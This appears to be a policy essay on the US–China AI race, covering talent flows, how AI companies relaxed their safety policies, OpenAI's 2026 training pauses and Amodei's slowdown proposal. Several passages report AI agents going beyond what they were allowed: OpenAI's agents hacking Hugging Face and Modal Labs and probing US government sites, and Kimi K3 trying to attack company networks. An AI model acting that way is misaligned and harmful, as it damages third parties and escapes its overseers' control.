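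China's lead is far larger by country of origin than by workplace, at 57 to 13 percent in Carnegie's sample, because many researchers from China work abroad and most of those working in the United States come from elsewhere. About 69 percent of the authors with a first degree from China now work there, and they make up nearly all of China's AI researchers at the conference. The United States keeps 89 percent of its own graduates, but they make up only about a third of the authors who work there.

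Researchers can also be counted by where they attended graduate school. The Economist found that about three fifths of the authors who began in China also did their postgraduate studies there, and that this group made up roughly 30 percent of all authors. The others might be counted under China by origin, under the United States by training, and under either country by workplace.

The ranking by employer has changed too. By Carnegie's count, Google had the most authors in 2022 and Peking University had the most in 2025. In AI World's data, Tsinghua ranks first and Google second. Some of the difference may come from people with two jobs. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading authors combine a university post with one at a major AI laboratory, and it counts both affiliations.

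American companies depend heavily on people who studied in China. According to a leaked list from mid-2025, half of the researchers at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were from China. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Counting by contributors' origin would make part of the work on GPT-5 Chinese, although the company and the model are American.

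The US share can fall without a drop in the number of good researchers working there. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. Applying the workplace shares to those totals, US output rose from about 840 papers to 2,000, while Chinese output rose from about 160 to 2,400. American output therefore more than doubled, and Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. "Elite" also now describes about four times as many papers, so the conference is less exclusive in absolute terms.

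### Who is there and who is moving

All these shares are based on stocks, meaning the number of people in a place at a given time. A flow is the number who move during a period. Stocks and flows can lead to different conclusions, and headlines often confuse them.

Fortune (2026) repeats Stanford HAI's claim that no other country comes close to the United States in its number of AI researchers and developers. The data behind this claim cover 220,520 people in the United States, but Zeki, the firm that collected them, identifies talent only outside China, so the ranking leaves out America's main rival. Digital Science, which includes China, counts 51,000 active AI researchers there and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Zeki's American figure is almost 16 times Digital Science's, so the two are clearly based on very different definitions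 of a researcher.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but its chart shows net flow, which also falls when more people leave. The 12-month average dropped from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, as the averaging suggests, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, or 0.14 percent of the 220,520 already there. The total number in a country can therefore stay almost the same for years after the net flow drops sharply.

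Carnegie also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures seem to cover moves over whole careers, some of them decades ago, rather than one year's migration, because they nearly equal the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every American in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. Much of this imbalance comes from the different sizes of the two groups, since more than four times as many authors started in China as in the United States. After adjusting for that, a researcher who started in China was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American was to work in China.

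Following the same people over time measures movement better. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 of whom had studied in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to China and 3 had gone elsewhere, a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 percent.

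This result is consistent with the growth of China's share. The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers who had already arrived, but newer graduates are more likely to stay in China. Among authors with a first degree from China, 37 percent worked in China in 2019, 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. Carnegie attributes the change to China's growing AI industry and stricter American visa rules, but doesn't separate the two effects.

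The Economist calculates that researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues. The ratio doubled from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, so the projection assumes roughly a second doubling. China's researchers are also younger, with 47 percent still students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Many of those students have yet to choose where to work, and a change in American visa policy could affect them much more than people with settled careers.

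### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that most Chinese researchers stay in America. It traces the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year, and most of the 49 had since gone to China.

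A June 2026 update by the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 with American experience, most of whom were in China, had the most citations on average.

The two studies reach opposite results about return because they start with different groups of researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in the United States and looked at where they went. Zegart and Johnston began with authors at a Chinese company, most of whom had to be in China to work there. Their data are good evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory mostly with people trained in China, but can't show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States.

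The career records may also contain errors. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public database of papers that infers whether two authors with the same name are the same person. They found DeepSeek authors who supposedly worked at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. They also list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, though Liang studied and built his companies in Hangzhou. Mistakes like these would probably make DeepSeek look more international than it is.

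Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people assumed, and compare them with the 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's core group of 31, who had worked on all five papers, had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for OpenAI's authors. But the OpenAI figure covers all 265 authors, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, so OpenAI's full team had the higher median.

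### Moves from one company to another

These studies mainly follow people between countries. A company's lead depends more on moves between companies, which usually don't require anyone to emigrate. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many of the 87 researchers who stayed in America moved from universities to companies during the six years. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies and 40 were professors. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven large technology firms, such as Google, Meta or Nvidia.

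One researcher's move can matter more than the average suggests. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, founded Moonshot in 2023 after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Three years later, Moonshot had the best Chinese model on the ECI. A count of researchers gives Yang the same weight, one in a hundred, as someone who went to China and never worked on a large model.

DeepSeek's core group seems to have been unusually stable. By February 2025, 31 people had worked on all five papers, and by April 2026, 31 had worked on all seven. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so these are almost certainly the same people. Some of them may have left before the latest paper came out, but rivals probably learned more from DeepSeek's papers than from its former staff.

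How long a company can keep a method to itself depends partly on how many people know it. If n people know it and each has a chance r of leaving in a given year, the average time until the first one leaves is about 1/(n × r) years. The researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left the country at a rate of 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, a method known to 100 people would leave the country after about five months on average, and one known to 10 people after about four years. If researchers moved between American companies five times as often, the same methods would reach another American company after about one month and ten months. The factor of five is only an assumption, but if researchers do change companies more often than they leave the country, a secret may last longer against a foreign rival than against a domestic one.

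Knowing a method does not by itself give a laboratory a better model. Researchers who change jobs can take ideas with them, but not their old employer's chips or trained models. Meta recruited heavily from other leading laboratories in 2025, but its best model was still 7.3 ECI points behind Anthropic's in September 2026. Hiring also can't explain how OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within eight days in November, because a new employee could not have trained a model in that time.

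Staff moves are therefore more likely to shorten a lead over several months or years, especially a lead that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. If Liang is right that researchers go where they can run many experiments, a company that paused alone for a long time might also lose some of them to rivals that had not paused.

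## What companies and governments have relaxed, and which rival they named

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It promised to do this even if its competitors didn't. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

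### A promise that depends on being ahead

In the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay its work in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
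- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak protections, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic may still pause in that case, and it made this explicit in version 3.1 in April, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The log lists no change to the promises about competitors in versions 3.1 to 3.3. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, according to the policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

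The first promise requires a lead over every competitor, so America's lead over China doesn't trigger it. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within eight days in November, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead then, even though Chinese models were months behind.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race it expected.

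Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the policy. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said a single company might find the strictest protections impossible, such as a security standard against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

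Anthropic put more weight on rivals when speaking to the press. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the change but wasn't wrong. He added that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

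None of these explanations named a company or a country. The closest rival was OpenAI, which Anthropic had nearly matched on the ECI earlier that month. The best Chinese model was at least six months behind. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

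### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's safety policy also depends on what rivals do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

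OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, blocking the same request in ChatGPT prevents less harm. The reasoning makes much less sense for a model that causes harm without being instructed to, because OpenAI's agents are no safer when a rival's are uncontrolled.

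Because the clause depends on a rival's safeguards rather than how close the rival is, a developer that is months behind could trigger it if its model is capable enough to be dangerous. Kimi K3's safeguards, for example, didn't stop it from trying to attack company networks. A Chinese open-weight model might therefore be more likely to trigger the clause than a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor for most of 2026.

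OpenAI did not name a rival in the clause, though its closest competitor at the time was Google. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the clause was probably still in force then.

### Shorter and less frequent tests

The framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The timing is consistent with racing pressure, because OpenAI had led the ECI for almost a year after releasing GPT-4, but by April 2025 it and Google were overtaking each other within weeks.

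But OpenAI's testing method had also changed. Under the framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, and slower in-depth studies follow only if the company's safety group wants more evidence. This could shorten reviews even without pressure from a rival. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether testers were finding fewer of the problems that later came to light.

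Anthropic has also relaxed some of its rules without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between its main evaluations from three months to six. It said the old schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of well, and admitted that it had recently missed a deadline by three days. In May 2025, the same month it first applied one of its security standards, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It said the dangers in question didn't warrant that protection.

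Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders can't tell whether a release date also played a part. Counting only decisions that a company blames on a competitor could therefore miss some racing pressure.

### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians are more willing to name a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives several examples from 2025:

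- In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI for military and surveillance purposes.
- In March OpenAI and Google advised the US government on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.
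- In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The ban did not become law.

The government published the plan that July under the title *Winning the Race*.

OpenAI thus described two different rivals within about a month: the Chinese Communist Party when writing to the government, and "another frontier AI developer" in its safety framework. China was unusually close in early 2025, but it was Google that soon moved ahead of OpenAI.

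Appeals to patriotism in this debate are older than DeepSeek's success. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used stories about AI's future to support some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Chinese models were still far behind when the hearings began, so this kind of argument evidently didn't depend on a close Chinese competitor.

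Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows companies down considerably, and racing without regulation makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

He argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These percentages, like Stanford HAI's later 2.7 percent, are a poor measure of the gap, but his conclusion doesn't depend on them, because the lag of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI reports is also short compared with how long a law usually stays in force.

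His case against the second is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A carmaker can usually survive a few months' delay, but an AI company can lose first place several times in that time.

The size of the lead seems to matter little to those who argue against regulation. In July 2026 David Sacks argued for light regulation because America seemed to be losing its lead. In September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", saying that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" and that he intended to keep it that way (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Trump had a point about the lead, since GPT-6 Astra was then nearly 9 ECI points ahead of Kimi K3. But if a small lead and a large one both count against regulation, measuring the lead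 could not change the conclusion.

There is less evidence about China. Abiri thinks the same logic limits regulation there, but one study he cites shows Beijing using regulation to compete. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2022 that China's enforcement against internet platforms was a way to push large technology companies towards AI and other core technologies.

Moonshot made the clearest decision by a Chinese company when it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. This also goes against the expected pattern, because Moonshot was behind the American leaders. It is one case, and open weights gave Moonshot a special reason for caution, but a company that is behind evidently doesn't always cut its safety work.

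### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence against strong racing pressure is OpenAI's announcement on 18 August 2026 that it was slowing development. On 21 July it had revealed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a two-week pause in testing, with some of the largest planned training runs still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that new safeguards, including more monitoring by other AI models, would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20 percent on average.

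OpenAI was about 0.8 ECI points behind Anthropic at the time. If falling behind makes companies less careful, as the volunteers' behaviour weakly suggested, this was a bad time to slow down. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, Semafor reported.

However, the two-week pause gave up little progress. At the usual rate of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks are worth about half a point, less than the margin of error on most scores.

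The safeguards may have cost more. Suppose they added 20 percent to all of OpenAI's training, and that its computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's. The extra burden would then equal

12 × ln(1.2) / ln(3.3) ≈ 1.8 months

of growth. That is an upper limit because the burden falls on only parts of training. But it lasts for as long as the safeguards do, and even half of it would exceed the three weeks that 0.8 points represent. The safeguards are therefore stronger evidence than the pause that OpenAI was willing to give something up.

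OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement. On 25 September it paused training again, this time while it was ahead, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. By mid-November OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic.

OpenAI's reasons for slowing down are hard to establish. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". TechSpot points out that little more than a week before the August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with action in the Senate if they didn't slow down. Fear of an accident, damage to its reputation or the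 threat of legislation could each have led to the decision.

Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause in August. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nick Moës, head of the policy organisation The Future Society, warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down and others didn't, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Axios also reports a fear among American companies and policymakers of losing the frontier to China. A rule for American companies would address Moës's worry about Anthropic but not the fear of losing to China.

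### Anthropic's six-week delay

Three months later, on 30 November, Anthropic also delayed a new model. The company postponed the release by six weeks because the filters that detect misuse weren't yet good enough for such a capable model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

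At the usual rate of progress, a six-week delay equals about 1.6 ECI points, three times as much as OpenAI's two-week pause. Anthropic was then roughly level with OpenAI on the ECI, so it had no lead there to lose. It also limited its employees' use of the model, which may be the more damaging part of a delay. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train their successors.

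The promises about competitors in version 3.0 probably wouldn't have required any of this, since Anthropic had no significant lead. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause, but it still held back a model in November. A company can therefore continue a behaviour after dropping its commitment to it, although a voluntary delay is easier to abandon. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by alone while competitors overtook it.

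As with OpenAI, politics may have contributed. The announcement came less than a month after midterm elections marked by a backlash against AI, and Democratic leaders had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

### Do companies also compete to be safe?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. He calls the improvement a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media.

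He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. The upward pull is strongest when Anthropic leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

The best example of the upward pull is from 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first one. The recruitment story is harder to assess, because Amodei doesn't name the practices or say how many companies adopted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

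Companies can copy each other's weaker policies as easily as stronger ones. After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't make.

Anthropic has given embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If Amodei is right, other leading companies should soon do something similar. But the White House has also called for such steps across the industry, so their doing so wouldn't by itself show that competition for employees or customers was the cause.

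### Whether a national lead made companies more careful

If America's lead over China gave American companies room for safety work, we would expect them to have relaxed their policies when the lead was small and added precautions when it was large. The table compares the main decisions with both kinds of lead. The last column is based on when American models first reached the best Chinese model's level on the ECI. The August and September entries assume that Kimi K3 was about as good as GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in early March.

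| Decision | Rival named | Company's position among American firms | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, April 2025 | "another frontier AI developer" | Trading first place with Google | about 4 months |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | "competitors" | Close to OpenAI | 6 to 10 months |
| OpenAI announces a slowdown, August 2026 | none | 0.8 points behind Anthropic | 5 to 6 months |
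| OpenAI pauses again, September 2026 | none | about 2 points ahead of Anthropic | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic delays a model, November 2026 | none | Level with OpenAI | no ECI figure |

The clearest difference among the decisions is that all three delays came after the Hugging Face attack, so an accident may have influenced the companies more than any rival's position. The national lead doesn't explain the decisions, because Anthropic dropped its promise when that lead was at least as long as when OpenAI first slowed down. The distance between American firms doesn't explain them either, since a domestic rival was close every time. Five decisions are too few to be sure, and each company may have known about unreleased models that changed its view of its own position.

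The rival a company names is also weak evidence of why it relaxed a rule. Blaming competition makes the change look unavoidable. It also supported the case Anthropic was already making for regulating the whole industry. OpenAI, too, had a reason to mention China, because it was writing to a government that wanted to win a race.

Internal records from before each decision would be better evidence, especially if they showed a company changing its testing schedule after a rival's unexpected release. Without them, outsiders could compare how long companies test models just after a competitor overtakes them with how long they test at other times, but only if companies published when testing began and ended.

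## Autumn 2026: proposals to spend a national lead on slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, and only for weeks. In September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up America's lead over China.

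### From embedded evaluators to talks with China

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so capabilities had advanced much faster since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a swarm of agents with similar flaws but greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little use for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers.

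Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, an employee's access, so that they can check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
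- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei restated the plan in November. In this version, democratic governments and companies govern the pace of AI development together, and the United States seeks coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

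### One company's month and the country's seven

Amodei's plan assumes that companies can use a lead that belongs to their country, but no company can do so alone. In the earlier example, an American firm is one month ahead of a domestic rival and seven months ahead of China. If it halves its speed and nobody else does, the rival draws level after two months. The first firm makes one month of progress in that time, so it gains one extra month for safety. Meanwhile, the rival keeps advancing the American frontier at nearly full speed, so hardly any of the lead over China is used for safety.

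If all the American firms halve their speed together, their ranking stays the same, so the rival that matters is Chinese. If they lead that rival by seven months, it catches up after 14 months, which gives the American firms seven extra months to do the same work.

The agreement might need to include only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Moonshot was closer to Anthropic on the September ECI than xAI or Meta was. If the companies outside the agreement all improved at the same speed, its three members could use up the whole national lead before xAI or Meta caught them. In practice xAI and Meta might catch up sooner, since they can buy chips that Moonshot can't, and researchers might leave the slower companies to join them.

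Others had made similar proposals. In August, *America First* asked whether the United States could pace AI alone, since the case for a global deal assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. In November, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) argued that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the lead over China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google needed to coordinate.

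### A waiver, a lawsuit and two legal systems

Sam Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk quickly posted that "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

A company can admit evaluators without asking its rivals, but limits on speed are legally much harder because they require competitors to agree to improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

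On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the losses they can prove). A slowdown could harm customers who pay for subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

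The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this reasoning, companies would take a legal risk just by publicly asking whether they may coordinate.

An American waiver would also leave a problem in Europe. Constantin explains that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. The EU's only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

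A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The plaintiffs stress that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. The legislation Amodei outlined in November is therefore legally safer than a private agreement, but Congress would have to pass it and may not want to.

### Objections to the plan and to its author

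*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. A joint slowdown does tend to keep the companies in the same order, which benefits those in front.

Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on funders with a stake in the company.

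This matters for the plan because companies are unlikely to keep slowing down if they can't tell whether their rivals are cheating. Anthropic's evaluators have the right to publish what they find, which should help. A law requiring that evaluators get access, as Amodei proposed in November, would answer Karpf's objection better, especially if the government also paid the evaluators.

Other critics care more about China, as in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Amodei hadn't proposed a moratorium, but the same worry applies to a slowdown. Whether it is justified depends on how fast Chinese companies would improve while American ones held back.

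### How long a lead lasts at half speed

If no deal with China is possible, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, the answer depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. Their "US-derived capabilities" include distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in Chinese research.

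A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the lead is L months at the usual speed, and both countries have been improving equally fast. American companies slow to a fraction s of that speed, and a share d of Chinese progress slows with them. Chinese companies then move at (1 − d) + d × s, so the lead lasts

L / [(1 − s) × (1 − d)] months.

Seven months is a realistic lead for late 2026. In a reply to Abu Baker, the commenter StanislavKrym pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the ECI, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. The lag was six months on release and seven by late November.

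If American companies halve their speed and Chinese progress is independent of American progress, the lead lasts 7 / 0.5 = 14 months. If half of Chinese progress slows with American progress, Chinese companies slow to three quarters of their usual speed, and the lead lasts 7 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 28 months.

The extra time for safety is shorter than this, because American companies keep improving during the slowdown. In 14 months at half speed they make seven months of progress, so they gain seven months of extra time. In 28 months they gain 14. In general the gain is L / (1 − d), whatever speed they choose. A complete stop would give the same extra time as a slowdown to half speed, but would use up the lead in half as many months.

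Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a seven-month lead, gaining one year requires at least 42 percent of Chinese progress to slow with American progress, and gaining two years requires at least 71 percent. Even then, the United States would have used up its entire lead by the end. It could keep its lead, as Amodei also wants, only if Chinese companies slowed down as much as American ones.

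### Copying from models that already exist

The 28-month figure assumes that the US-derived half of Chinese progress slows as soon as American companies slow down, which may well be wrong. Their existing models would still be several months ahead of China's, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them, so that half might continue at full speed until there is nothing left to copy.

| What happens to the US-derived half | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
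|---|---|---|---|
| It continues at full speed | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| It slows with American progress | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| American companies and officials cut it off | 50% | It does not shrink | No limit from China |

In the first case, China would catch up after 14 months but would not immediately pull ahead, because its companies would have nothing left to copy and would continue at half speed, the same as the Americans. Their dependence on American models would then do little to protect the American lead but a lot to prevent a Chinese one.

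Not all US-derived capabilities slow when American laboratories do. Smuggled chips still work during an American slowdown, and researchers who have returned to China keep what they learned. Distillation and the use of American models in research depend more directly on new American releases. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a significant influence and seems comparatively easy to fix. Blocking it would move China towards the last row of the table, where even a long slowdown does not use up the lead.

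### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that by September, American federal agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of training on American models.

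In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms also help supply the training data. The committees had received classified briefings and consulted American developers, but their investigation was mainly about why American businesses adopt Chinese models. The word "much" is also imprecise and could mean 30 percent or 80 percent.

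The committees also warn against assuming that Chinese models are still six months behind in hacking. They cite a model by Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an American developer judged the Z.ai model comparable to it at building complete attacks. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The larger change is that anyone can download the Z.ai model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

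The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much Chinese models gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the ten trillion or more that developers often use in pretraining, but it is a lot for the later stages of training.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data mostly serves as a starting point for those later stages. The large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. The author, whose company also distils, suspects that Chinese laboratories distil mainly because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write training data. China has plenty of such experts, so cutting off distillation would raise costs and take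 time to work around, but would not stop progress.

In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) concludes from Chinese academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026 that distillation is essential to China's rise. In Cheung's account, the most valuable ability to copy is step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build. The two views overlap more than they seem to, since copied reasoning can give a model the starting point it needs for reinforcement learning. They differ on how hard it would be for a Chinese laboratory to produce that starting point itself.

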